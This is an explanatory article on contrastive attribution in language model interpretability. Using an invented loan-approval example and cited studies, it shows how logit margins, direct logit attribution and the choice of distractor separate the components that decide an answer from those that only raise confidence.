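# Contrastive Attribution: Telling Apart the Model Components That Choose an Answer and Those That Only Raise Confidence

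## How a language model turns internal activity into an answer

Contrastive attribution is a method for explaining why a language model gave one answer and not another. It is part of interpretability research, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Thousands of parts inside a language model each add something to the score of every possible answer. Some favour one answer over its rival. Others only raise the model's confidence in whatever it was about to output, and a careless analysis mistakes them for parts that affected the choice. Contrastive attribution separates the two kinds by explaining the gap between the chosen answer's score and a rival's.

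Suppose a lender gives a language model an applicant's income, debts and repayment record, and tells it to reply with one word, "approve" or "deny". The model replies "approve". An auditor checking the decision asks which parts of the model made it output "approve" rather than "deny". That question is narrower than asking which parts made "approve" likely. A part that responds to the one-word instruction may raise "approve" and "deny" equally, even for an applicant with no income. The difference comes from the arithmetic of the model's last few steps, which is short enough to do by hand.

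### Tokens, heads and the running sum

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still study, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure then picks the most likely token or draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats. If "approve" and "deny" are each one token, the loan decision happens at a single position, the last before the reply.

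Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector (a list of numbers, 768 of them in GPT-2 Small) and add further vectors to it layer by layer. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream and treat it as the model's backbone. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream does no processing of its own, so whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers to use unless one of them cancels it.

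Each layer adds two types of output to the stream, one of which comes from attention heads, which move information between positions. At the last position of the loan prompt, a head computes a weight for every position up to that point, takes the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, multiplies the result by a fixed learned matrix and adds it to the stream. Information about the applicant's debts from many tokens earlier can thus reach the position where the model answers. Engineers usually describe the heads in a layer as one joined block, but Elhage and colleagues showed that the block is mathematically equal to separate heads that run in parallel and add their outputs. Giving each head its own share of an answer makes sense only because of this equivalence.

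The other output comes from the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a number from the stream, called its activation, and multiplies a fixed output vector by it. The layer's output is the sum of these scaled vectors. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so this sum can be split into many parts, one per neuron.

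A component is a part of the model whose output a researcher can isolate, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. These units are convenient but perhaps not natural. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and that some representations may span several layers. An attribution can therefore correctly calculate how much a head contributes without showing what the head does.

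### From the sum to a score for each token

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one raw score per token, the logit. It first normalises the stream, which keeps its size under control, and then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, a learned table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of the normalised stream with that token's vector. Since the stream is a sum, the logit is one too, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out. Writing $h_c$ for the output of component $c$ (the token's starting vector counts as one), $u_t$ for the unembedding vector of token $t$ and $s$ for the normalisation scale:

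$$z_t = \frac{1}{s}\sum_c h_c \cdot u_t$$

In models that use RMSNorm, such as Llama 3, $s$ is the length of the whole stream vector divided by the square root of its dimension. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the vector's entries and applies learned multipliers and offsets. Elhage and colleagues point out that everything except the scaling is fixed, so a researcher can fold it into the unembedding vectors in advance. The formula omits any constants left over, which are tied to a token and not to any component.

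Here is the loan decision with invented numbers and a vocabulary of four tokens. The third token, "refer", would pass the file to a human, and "the" stands for all irrelevant tokens. The entries are the dot products $h_c \cdot u_t$, and the scale $s$ is 2.

| Component | approve | deny | refer | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MLP layer B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Head C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
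| Everything else | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Logit (sum ÷ 2) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The formula is not purely additive, because the scale $s$ depends on the whole stream and a change in any one component changes the divisor for all the others. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, split the effect of a change to the stream into a direct term, which is the change divided by the old scale, and an indirect term, which comes from the new scale acting on everything else. The indirect term can be nonzero even when the change is orthogonal to the direction that separates the two answers. It was small when they deleted sentences from prompts to a representative pair of open models. It may matter more for individual components, since Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that act mostly through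 the scale.

### Probabilities and the margin

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

For the loan example, the four exponentials are 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 31.2. "Approve" gets 64.4% of the probability, "deny" 23.7%, "refer" 8.7% and "the" 3.2%.

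Each probability depends on every logit in the vocabulary, because all of them enter the total. The comparison of two tokens does not. Taking logarithms gives $\log P(t) = z_t - C$, where $C$ is the logarithm of the total and is the same for every token, so it drops out of a difference:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{approve})}{P(\text{deny})} = z_{\text{approve}} - z_{\text{deny}}$$

The left side is the log-odds of "approve" against "deny". The right side is the margin, which is the logit of the target (the answer being explained) minus the logit of the distractor (the rival answer). In the example the margin is 1, so the odds are about 2.7 to 1. A margin of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, and a negative margin means the distractor is more likely.

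An outside auditor can compute the margin exactly from two log-probabilities. This is useful because many commercial services hide their logits and return log-probabilities for only a few likely tokens, which is too little to recover $C$ or any single logit. Chlenski and colleagues used the margin to compare open and closed models with the same measure, but had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which give users no log-probabilities.

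### Shifting, lifting and stretching the logits

Components can change the logits in ways that produce similar scores but affect the answer very differently. The following table shows the effects of some simple changes to the logits in the loan example. The last column gives the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. For four tokens, entropy ranges from zero, when one token has all the probability, to about 1.39, when all four are equally likely.

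| Change to the logits | New logits | Probabilities (approve, deny, refer, the) | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 64.4%, 23.7%, 8.7%, 3.2% | 1 | 0.95 |
| Add 5 to every logit | 8, 7, 6, 5 | 64.4%, 23.7%, 8.7%, 3.2% | 1 | 0.95 |
| Add 2 to "approve" and "deny" | 5, 4, 1, 0 | 71.8%, 26.4%, 1.3%, 0.5% | 1 | 0.67 |
| Multiply every logit by 2 | 6, 4, 2, 0 | 86.5%, 11.7%, 1.6%, 0.2% | 2 | 0.46 |
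| Multiply every logit by ½ | 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0 | 45.5%, 27.6%, 16.7%, 10.2% | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Adding 5 to every logit multiplies every exponential by about 148, but dividing by the total cancels this factor, so the probabilities don't change. A logit therefore has meaning only relative to other logits. Head C in the earlier table adds 0.5 to the "approve" logit but has no effect on the model's output, because it adds the same amount to every other logit. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) used this property in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* to subtract a shared vector from every row of the unembedding matrix before compressing it, after checking that the shift left the uncompressed model's predictions the same up to rounding error.

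Some models, including Gemma 4, are an exception because they pass their logits through a squashing function (tanh) that limits how large a logit can get. Shifting every logit by the same amount before this step changes the margins between them. For example, with an invented cap of 5, logits of 3 and 2 become about 2.69 and 1.90, a margin of 0.79. If both are first shifted up by 5, they become about 4.61 and 4.43, and the margin falls to 0.18. Kadav and colleagues had to restore the shift before the squashing step to keep the model's predictions intact.

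A stronger version of MLP layer B would add 2 to both "approve" and "deny". This would raise the probability of "approve" from 64.4% to 71.8%, but "deny" would rise in the same proportion, with both gains coming from "refer" and "the". However much the two increase together, "approve" can never pass 73.1%, its share when only the two answers remain. Such an increase can't change which of "approve" and "deny" is ahead, but it can change the model's output by moving both past a third token. If "refer" had started at 4, the model would have referred the file to a human before the increase and approved the loan after it.

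Multiplying every logit by a positive number preserves the whole ranking, from the likeliest token to the least likely. This is the operation that users of language models know as temperature: dividing the logits by a higher temperature flattens the distribution, and a lower temperature sharpens it. The normalisation scale works in the same way, since halving $s$ doubles every logit. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that, as the multiplier $\beta$ grows, the top probability rises and the entropy $H$ falls, at a rate given by the spread of the logits:

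$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(z)$ is the variance of the logits, weighted by the current probabilities. If all the logits are equal, stretching them has no effect.

Mattei and Loureiro also prove a converse. If a fixed linear rule for turning one set of logits into another never changes the top token, whatever the logits are, then it must multiply the logits by a positive factor and add at most a shift that is the same for every token. These are therefore the only linear operations that can change confidence without ever changing the choice. Raising "approve" and "deny" together can change the top token, as the "refer" example shows.

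Scaling the logits does change the margin, however. Doubling them took it from 1 to 2, and halving them took it to 0.5, though no positive factor can reverse its sign. An auditor who sees only that the margin grew between two versions of a model cannot tell whether something new favours approval or the logits were just scaled up.

The results on entropy hold for one token at a time. Mattei and Loureiro built a toy model that generates two tokens and applied the multiplier at each step, as real systems do. As the multiplier increased, the entropy of the two-token sequence fell, rose and fell again, because sharpening the first choice made the model more likely to pick a token that left the second very uncertain. This hardly matters for a one-word loan decision, but it would matter for a model that writes a paragraph before it decides.

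### What "confidence" means

Researchers use the word "confidence" for at least three different quantities. One is how concentrated the output distribution is, measured by the top probability or the entropy. Stolfo and colleagues use this meaning and measure concentration with entropy.

A model's output also has a margin, which is how far the model leans toward one answer over another. Chlenski and colleagues compared the log-odds of Llama 3-8B, an open Meta model, and GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. The squared correlation between the two models' log-odds was 0.66 overall, but only 0.42 among questions whose true answer was "yes" and 0.35 among those whose true answer was "no". They concluded that much of the apparent agreement was on the answer and not on "fine-grained confidence", meaning the size of the margin.

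Either concentration or margin can change while the other stays the same. In the table above, raising the logits of both answers lowered the entropy and left the margin at 1. Swapping the logits of "deny" and "the" in the original example, so that "the" has 2 and "deny" has 0, raises the margin of "approve" over "deny" from 1 to 3 but leaves the top probability at 64.4% and the entropy at 0.95. From here on, "confidence" alone means concentration.

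The remaining sense of confidence is stated confidence, which is what a model writes when a user asks how sure it is, such as "I am 80% sure". A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it gives 80% are right about 80% of the time. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes stated confidence from token probabilities and from behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer, and notes that a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on another. Researchers have not settled which signal is better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews comparisons that reached opposite conclusions, and reports that the result can change with how researchers run the comparison, even on identical answers.

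*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) contrasts a first-order account, in which stated confidence is the token probabilities put into words, with the possibility that the model separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question. The results in Kumaran's *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) are hard to reconcile with the first-order account. In four models, stated confidence predicted whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Calibrated token log-probabilities had no such gap, and their ability to predict abstention closely tracked their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran also found that pushing Gemma 4's internal activity along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the model abstained.

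If a lending model adds "I am 90% confident in this decision", that statement is a separate output with its own causes. It does not reveal the margin between "approve" and "deny", and an auditor has to explain the two separately.

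## Contrastive attribution: comparing the answer with a distractor

Explaining the margin between "approve" and "deny" answers a question of the form "why P rather than Q?", where P happened and Q is an alternative that did not. The philosopher Peter Lipton analysed such questions in his 1990 essay *Contrastive Explanation*. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to neural text classifiers and illustrated it with a hiring decision. A full answer to "why did the firm hire candidate X?" would include everything that led to the decision, even the fact that X applied. If the question is why the firm hired X rather than rejecting X, the answer can omit the application, since X applied either way. If the question is why the firm hired X rather than candidate Y, the answer can also omit a degree that both candidates hold.

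An attribution to the target's logit alone is like the full answer, because it counts everything that raised "approve", including whatever raised "deny" just as much. Contrastive attribution explains the margin instead. Since each logit is a sum over components, the margin is one too:

$$m = z_{\text{target}} - z_{\text{distractor}} = \frac{1}{s}\sum_c h_c \cdot (u_{\text{target}} - u_{\text{distractor}})$$

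A component with a positive term pushes the model toward the target, and one with a negative term pushes it toward the distractor. A component that adds the same amount to both answers has a term of zero.

### The direction that separates two answers

The margin depends on the final residual stream only through one direction, $u = u_{\text{target}} - u_{\text{distractor}}$. The same is true of a classifier, whose last layer has one weight vector per label. Jacovi and colleagues used this to strip a classifier's final internal vector $h$ down to the part that separates two labels, by projecting it onto $u$:

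$$C(h) = \frac{u u^\top}{u^\top u}\, h$$

Any direction at right angles to $u$ adds equally to both labels. Deleting it may change both logits, but the margin stays the same.

To measure how much some feature of the input mattered, they removed the feature and compared the target's share of the two labels' probability before and after:

$$\delta = \frac{p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{target}} + p_{\text{distractor}}} - \frac{q_{\text{target}}}{q_{\text{target}} + q_{\text{distractor}}}$$

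Here $p$ and $q$ are the model's probabilities before and after the removal. Each share equals $1/(1+e^{-m})$, so $\delta$ depends only on the two margins.

Jacovi and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-large, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Earlier researchers had found that such models lean toward entailment when the second sentence repeats words from the first. Jacovi and colleagues erased the linear traces of word overlap from the model's internal vectors. When the model had predicted entailment, the erasure had an effect of 0.433 with neutral as the distractor and only 0.006 with contradiction. Word overlap therefore helped the model tell entailment from neutral but did almost nothing to tell it from contradiction, a difference that a single importance score would have hidden.

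Their erasure removes only information that a linear rule can extract. A null result like 0.006 shows that the last layer did not use the cue, but an earlier layer may have.

### From a few labels to a whole vocabulary

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, argued that ordinary attribution is much less informative for language models than for classifiers, because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens rather than a few labels. When GPT-2 reads "Can you stop the dog from" and continues with "barking", ordinary methods usually give the highest score to the word just before the prediction, "from". That word matters because it requires a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking". When the distractor (which Yin and Neubig call the foil) is "crying", the highest score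 goes to "dog", and when it is "walking", the highest score goes to "stop".

They adapted three existing methods, each of which scores the words of the input rather than the components of the model. In the formulas below, $x_i$ is the embedding (the starting vector) of input token $i$, $q$ is the model's output score for a token, such as its logit, and $y_t$ and $y_f$ are the target and the distractor. The contrastive gradient norm measures how sensitive the margin is to small changes in a token's embedding:

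$$S^*_{GN}(x_i) = \big\lVert \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big) \big\rVert_1$$

Because the norm adds up absolute values, it has no sign and cannot show which answer the token favours. Contrastive gradient × input restores the sign by taking the dot product of the gradient with the embedding itself:

$$S^*_{GI}(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big) \cdot x_i$$

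Contrastive input erasure replaces the token's embedding with zeros, written $x_{\neg i}$, and runs the model again:

$$S^*_E(x_i) = \big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\big) - \big(q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big)$$

When the output score is a logit, contrastive erasure gives the margin on the full input minus the margin with one token removed. This measures the actual change, which gradient methods only estimate, but erasure needs an extra model run for every input token.

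Gradient × input also links these formulas to the sum over components. At the last layer, with the scale $s$ held fixed, the gradient of the margin is $(u_{\text{target}} - u_{\text{distractor}})/s$, so its dot product with a component's output is exactly that component's term in the sum.

### The early evidence

Yin and Neubig tested their methods on BLiMP, a collection of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, one grammatical and one not. One pair is "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". They wrote rules to mark the word that determines the correct form (here "teenagers") and checked how highly each method ranked it. One of their measures, mean reciprocal rank, averages 1 divided by the rank of the first marked word, so a method that always puts a marked word first scores 1.

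They used the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion. The contrastive versions did better on both models when averaged over all the grammatical patterns, but the results varied a lot between patterns. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank for GPT-2 on four of these patterns, with the ordinary version of each method before the arrow and the contrastive version after it. Distance is the average number of tokens from the marked word to the prediction.

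| Pattern | Distance | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Erasure | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun matches gender ("Katherine … herself") | 2.94 | 0.48 → 0.81 | 0.47 → 0.79 | 0.76 → 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Verb agrees across another noun ("A sketch of lights doesn't") | 3.94 | 0.58 → 0.62 | 0.37 → 0.63 | 0.43 → 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Verb agrees with nearby subject ("Jeffrey hasn't") | 1.13 | 0.95 → 0.91 | 0.94 → 0.89 | 0.72 → 0.84 | 0.85 |
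| Noun agrees with determiner ("that grocery store") | 1.00 | 0.60 → 0.41 | 0.98 → 0.60 | 0.60 → 0.36 | 0.45 |

In the last row, contrast made all three methods worse, and two of them fell below random scores. The distance between the marked word and the prediction probably explains much of this. Ordinary methods favour the word just before the prediction, so they score well when that word is the right one. Yin and Neubig found that, for most methods, the advantage of contrast grew with distance. There were exceptions. On sentences that depend on "even" and "ever", for example, contrast cut erasure's score on GPT-Neo from 0.96 to 0.56, although the marked word was about three tokens away.

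Yin and Neubig also ran a user study with ten graduate students in machine learning. Each student saw sentence beginnings with two possible next words and guessed which one GPT-2 had given the higher probability, for 4,000 guesses in total. GPT-2 was right on half of the sentences, so the students could not do well by picking the correct word. Their accuracy was 61.4% with no explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient × input and 65.6% with contrastive gradient × input. With erasure, it was 63.1% for the ordinary form and 64.6% for the contrastive form. Their statistical model estimated the effect of contrast at 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.050). On the sentences where GPT-2 was wrong, accuracy never passed 52.3%, and contrast made no significant difference (p = 0.46). An auditor usually needs an explanation most when the model has made a mistake, so the study is weak support for showing such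 scores to people.

Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, questioned whether contrast matters. They trained three types of model, in three sizes each, on four text-classification datasets and found that contrastive and ordinary explanations agreed closely. They also asked people to mark the words that justified a person's occupation in 100 short biographies, with and without a named alternative, and the marked words again agreed closely. This result counts against the claim that people always explain by contrast. It applies less to language models, because a classifier with a few labels doesn't have the many irrelevant tokens whose scores a component could lower. A language model's loan decision falls between the two cases, since only two answers matter but the model still scores its full vocabulary.

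In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) computed how much each input token added to the target's logit at each layer and subtracted what it added to the distractor's. In one sentence where GPT-2 Small had to choose between "has" and "have", their score picked out "report", the noun the verb has to agree with. The three methods of Yin and Neubig missed it and gave conflicting results. Across the BLiMP patterns tested and two other datasets, the new scores consistently matched the grammar better.

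They left out two BLiMP patterns because many of the sentences begin with a word such as "many" or "most", which shows that the subject is plural just as well as the noun does. A model could use either word, but the rule accepts only one. All tests of this type share this weakness, because they check an attribution against the word a grammarian would use, and the model may use a different one.

### The loan decision, component by component

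Suppose four components supply all the logits for the loan decision, with the scale $s$ fixed at 1. The format component responds to the instruction to reply with one of two words. The credit component responds to the repayment record, and the name component to the applicant's name. The offset component raises every token's logit equally. The numbers are again invented.

| Component | approve | deny | refer | the |
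|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Name | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Offset | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Logit | 7.75 | 6.25 | 3 | 3 |

The offset component cancels in the softmax, so the probabilities are the same as if "refer" and "the" had logits of 0. "Approve" has a probability of 0.81 and "deny" has 0.18.

Attribution to the "approve" logit alone uses the first column, where the top three components are format with 4, offset with 3 and credit with 1. Format and offset contribute nothing to the choice, and one of them has no effect on the output. Attribution to the margin subtracts the second column from the first, which gives credit +2, name −0.5, and format and offset 0. These add up to the margin of 1.5.

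The next table shows what happens when each component is removed in turn.

| Component removed | P(approve) | P(deny) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.18 | 1.5 |
| Format | 0.46 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| Credit | 0.37 | 0.61 | −0.5 |
| Name | 0.87 | 0.12 | 2 |
| Offset | 0.81 | 0.18 | 1.5 |

Removing the format component lowers the probability of "approve" from 0.81 to 0.46, but "deny" shrinks in the same proportion, so "approve" stays about 4.5 times as likely as "deny". The lost probability goes to "refer" and "the", which the model now outputs about 44% of the time if it samples tokens at random. The format component therefore affects whether the lender gets a usable answer. Its contrastive score is 0 because removing it doesn't change how likely "approve" is relative to "deny". Only removing the credit component turns an approval into a denial.

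The cancellation works for logits and log-probabilities, but not for probabilities. The probability of "approve" minus that of "deny" is 0.63 with the format component and 0.36 without it. An auditor who subtracts probabilities would still credit the format component with a large share of the decision.

Contrast also does not remove components that stretch all the logits together, since these change the margin too.

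### Target support and distractor suppression

A component can get a contrastive score of 0 by doing nothing or by making two large contributions that cancel. To tell these cases apart, *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) splits each score into two parts that add up to it. Target support is what the component adds to the target's logit. Distractor suppression is what it subtracts from the distractor's logit, so it is negative when the component raises that logit.

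In the loan example, the credit component has a target support of 1 and a distractor suppression of 1. Visser and colleagues call this evidence directly contrastive, since it raises one answer and lowers the other. The format component has values of 4 and −4, so its evidence is shared. A component that added 2 to "approve" and did not change "deny" would be one-sided.

Visser and colleagues developed the method for images, using a ResNet50 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They scored visual concepts, which are recurring patterns in the network's activity that an algorithm extracts, ten for each class. They then compared beagles with English foxhounds, which the network often confuses. One beagle concept had a strongly negative score, so it favoured "foxhound", although an ordinary importance ranking would have counted it as evidence for "beagle". Another concept was important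 for "beagle" in general but mattered much less in this comparison. Several concepts raised both logits, so their effects partly cancelled, as one would expect of features that all hounds share. When beagles were compared with Rhodesian ridgebacks, which the network rarely confuses with them, more of the same concepts clearly favoured "beagle". Visser and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why the network confuses one pair more than the other.

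To check the scores, the researchers deleted the two top-ranked concepts in each of 202 class pairs and measured whether the margin moved in the predicted direction. The margin moved further than when they deleted random concepts. Contrastive ranking also beat ordinary importance ranking, most clearly for concepts that favour the distractor. The concepts only approximate the network's activity, so the researchers trust the sign and order of the scores more than their exact size. They tested only one image network, so the result may not carry over to language models.

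The split also depends on an arbitrary zero point. Suppose one component adds 2 to "approve" and 0 to every other token, while another adds 1 to "approve" and −1 to every other token. Their contributions differ only by a constant shift, so they have the same effect on the output probabilities. Both correctly get a contrastive score of 2, but under the split, the first counts as one-sided and the second as directly contrastive. The parts are comparable only after an auditor fixes a zero point, for example by subtracting each component's average contribution over the whole vocabulary.

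### Choosing among several rivals

The result of a contrastive attribution can change with the choice of distractor. The following table shows the loan components' scores against "deny", against "refer" and against the average logit of all four tokens.

| Component | "approve" against "deny" | "approve" against "refer" | "approve" against the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Credit | 2 | 1 | 1 |
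| Name | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Offset | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.5 | 4.75 | 2.75 |

All three comparisons remove the offset component, but only the comparison with "deny" removes the format component. If the question is why the model decided the application itself instead of sending it to a human, "refer" is the right distractor, and the format component is the main reason.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) subtracts the average logit when the answer has no natural rival. GPT-2's raw logits are often around −100, and scores that add up to a raw logit mostly explain this arbitrary level. Subtracting the average removes this level, but it barely changes the scores of format components when the vocabulary is large. It halves the format score in the four-token example, but in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a component that raises only two of them has an average close to zero, so its score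 would stay near 4.

Another option is to compare the target with everything else at once. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) does this in order to trace a model's output back to its training documents. It uses the log-odds of the target against all the remaining probability:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = z_{\text{target}} - \log\sum_{k \neq \text{target}} e^{z_k}$$

The usual measure, $\log p$, has a gradient that shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 1, so it assigns little credit where the model is most certain. The log-odds don't have this problem, but they don't isolate the choice between two answers. In the loan example, removing the format component lowers them from 1.43 to −0.16.

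The same formula can group tokens that mean the same thing. A model might turn down an applicant with "deny", "Deny", "decline" or "reject", and a margin against "deny" alone would miss the other three. Taking the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all four logits gives one score for refusal. Visser and colleagues built group scores this way to compare, for example, dogs with all other classes.

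To see how much the distractor matters, Yin and Neubig used the 10,000 most frequent tokens as distractors for GPT-2 and clustered them by which input words influenced the model's choice of the target over each one. For the target "black", one cluster held other colours, and another held words such as "Asian", "English" and "American". GPT-2 thus drew on different parts of the text to choose "black" over "green" than to choose it over "English". An auditor studying race could easily pick a distractor from the colour cluster and get an accurate answer to a question about colour instead.

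### Real failures and longer answers

The loan prompt names both answers, but most text that a model generates has no obvious distractor. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had to choose one for each mistake they studied on four standard benchmarks. The target was the first token at which the model's output went wrong. Four other language models proposed this token, and human annotators checked the cases in which at least two agreed. The distractor was the highest-ranked alternative that corrected the model's output when substituted for the target.

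They also required a margin above 1. Running the same model at a lower numerical precision can change logits by up to about 0.5, so a small margin might come only from the hardware settings. The name component's score of −0.5 in the loan example is no larger in magnitude than this, so an auditor would want to check that it holds at a different precision.

Only a minority of mistakes yielded a usable pair: 17.0% on GAIA2 (long tasks for AI agents), 19.6% on EvalPlus (programming), 20.8% on IFEval (following instructions) and 40.7% on MATH (mathematics problems). The results from these pairs were often informative. For example, the small model Qwen3-0.6B used a comma after a user had forbidden commas. With the comma as the target and "and" as the distractor, the word "commas" in the instruction should have had a strongly negative score. It did in the larger Qwen3-4B, but not in Qwen3-0.6B.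 Many of the mathematics mistakes remained unexplained, such as a wrong digit after "$(1.0175)^{20} \approx 1.4$". Tan and colleagues put this down to their method, which scored whole internal vectors rather than single neurons.

Their method explains one token at a time, and they leave the comparison of whole phrases to future work. The difficulty shows up in the arithmetic. The log-probability of a longer answer is a sum over its tokens:

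$$\log P(y_1, \ldots, y_L) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \left(z_{y_t} - C_t\right)$$

Here $C_t$ is the logarithm of the softmax total at position $t$. If two answers start with the same tokens, the terms for those tokens cancel. At the first token where the answers differ, $C_t$ is still the same for both, so the difference is an ordinary logit margin. After that token, the model's input differs between the two answers, so $C_t$ no longer cancels and components that only change confidence can affect the comparison.

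The first word where two answers differ may not be enough to compare them. Suppose an auditor is comparing the replies "approved" and "not approved". The margin between "approved" and "not" is easy to compute, but "not" could also begin "not enough information", which isn't a denial. To score the denial itself, the auditor has to add the log-probability of "approved" after "not" to the log-probability of "not".

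*DeltaTrace* (2026) scores a span of any length in a fixed model response. It masks words in the prompt, measures how much the span's probability changes, and divides that change among the masked words so that their scores add up to the total. This handles long answers, but it explains one answer rather than the gap between two. An auditor could get a contrast by scoring a rival response the same way and subtracting, though the $C_t$ terms would not cancel.

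### A preference for the letter A

Auditors often ask the model to reply with a letter, such as A for approve and B for deny, so that both answers are one token long. But the margin between the two answers then includes any preference for the letter itself. Contrast removes only the effects that the two answers share, so it doesn't remove the effect of a component that raises A more than B regardless of the application. In their mortgage study *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found that the pretrained version of Google's Gemma-3-12B approved every application because its logit for A, the code for approval, was always higher than its logit for B.

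Swapping the labels exposes the problem. The auditor runs the same application twice, once with A for approve and once with A for deny, and computes the margin of approval over denial both times. If the model leans toward approval by $d$ and toward the letter A by $b$, and the two effects simply add, the margins are:

$$m_1 = d + b, \qquad m_2 = d - b$$

Half the sum of the margins gives $d$, and half the difference gives $b$. If the margins are 3.5 and −0.5, for example, the model approves the applicant under one labelling and denies them under the other. The lean toward approval, $d$, is 1.5, and the preference for A, $b$, is 2.

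The same check works for components. One that always raises A contributes +2 under one labelling and −2 under the other, so it averages to zero, while a credit component that contributes +2 both times still averages +2. The average is exact only if the two effects add, and a component may behave differently when the prompt changes, so a large gap between the two runs is a reason to doubt the average even when it looks reasonable.

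Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, used a more thorough version to find out which models can answer multiple-choice questions. They moved the correct answer through all four positions using each of the symbol sets A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X and 1/2/3/4, which makes 12 prompts per question. A model that always picks the same letter scores 25% on this test. They scored each model by its lowest average accuracy across the three symbol sets, so a good result on familiar symbols could not make up for a failure on unusual ones.

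Changing the symbols matters because a simple swap cannot separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first option. If the preference persists when the options are labelled Q and Z, position is the more likely cause. Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that Olmo 0724 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B sometimes gave high scores to A, B, C and D in their middle layers even when the prompt used other symbols, and switched to the right symbols only in late layers. An auditor reading the middle layers of such a model could find components that favour A but have no effect on the final answer.

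## Reading each component's contribution from the final layer

The loan tables use invented contributions. Researchers calculate real ones with direct logit attribution, which applies the sum over components to the vectors a model computes on a prompt.

### Scoring every component from one run

The auditor runs the model once on the loan prompt and saves the vector that each component adds to the residual stream at the last position. The auditor also saves the normalisation scale $s$ from that run and treats it as a constant. The direct score of component $c$ is its term in the margin: the dot product of its saved output with $u$ (the unembedding vector of "approve" minus that of "deny"), divided by $s$:

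$$a_c = \frac{h_c \cdot u}{s}$$

The saved outputs and the last token's starting vector add up to the final stream, so their scores add up to the margin. In a model with LayerNorm, the auditor also adds the fixed constants tied to the two tokens. If the total is off, the auditor has left out a component or handled the normalisation wrongly. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of why language models write the wrong plus or minus sign in mathematics, reports a check of this type in which the scores of a layer's heads added up exactly to the score of its whole attention output in every case.

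The method needs only one run, which produces every component's output. The remaining work is dot products. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues used the method on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023). Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads each, which makes 5,200 components if each MLP layer counts as one. Testing them by changing one at a time would take at least 5,200 runs per prompt.

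The score of a head also splits by input position, because its output is a weighted sum over positions. If $\alpha_j$ is the head's attention weight on position $j$ and $w_j$ is the vector it takes from there, after multiplication by its learned matrix, then:

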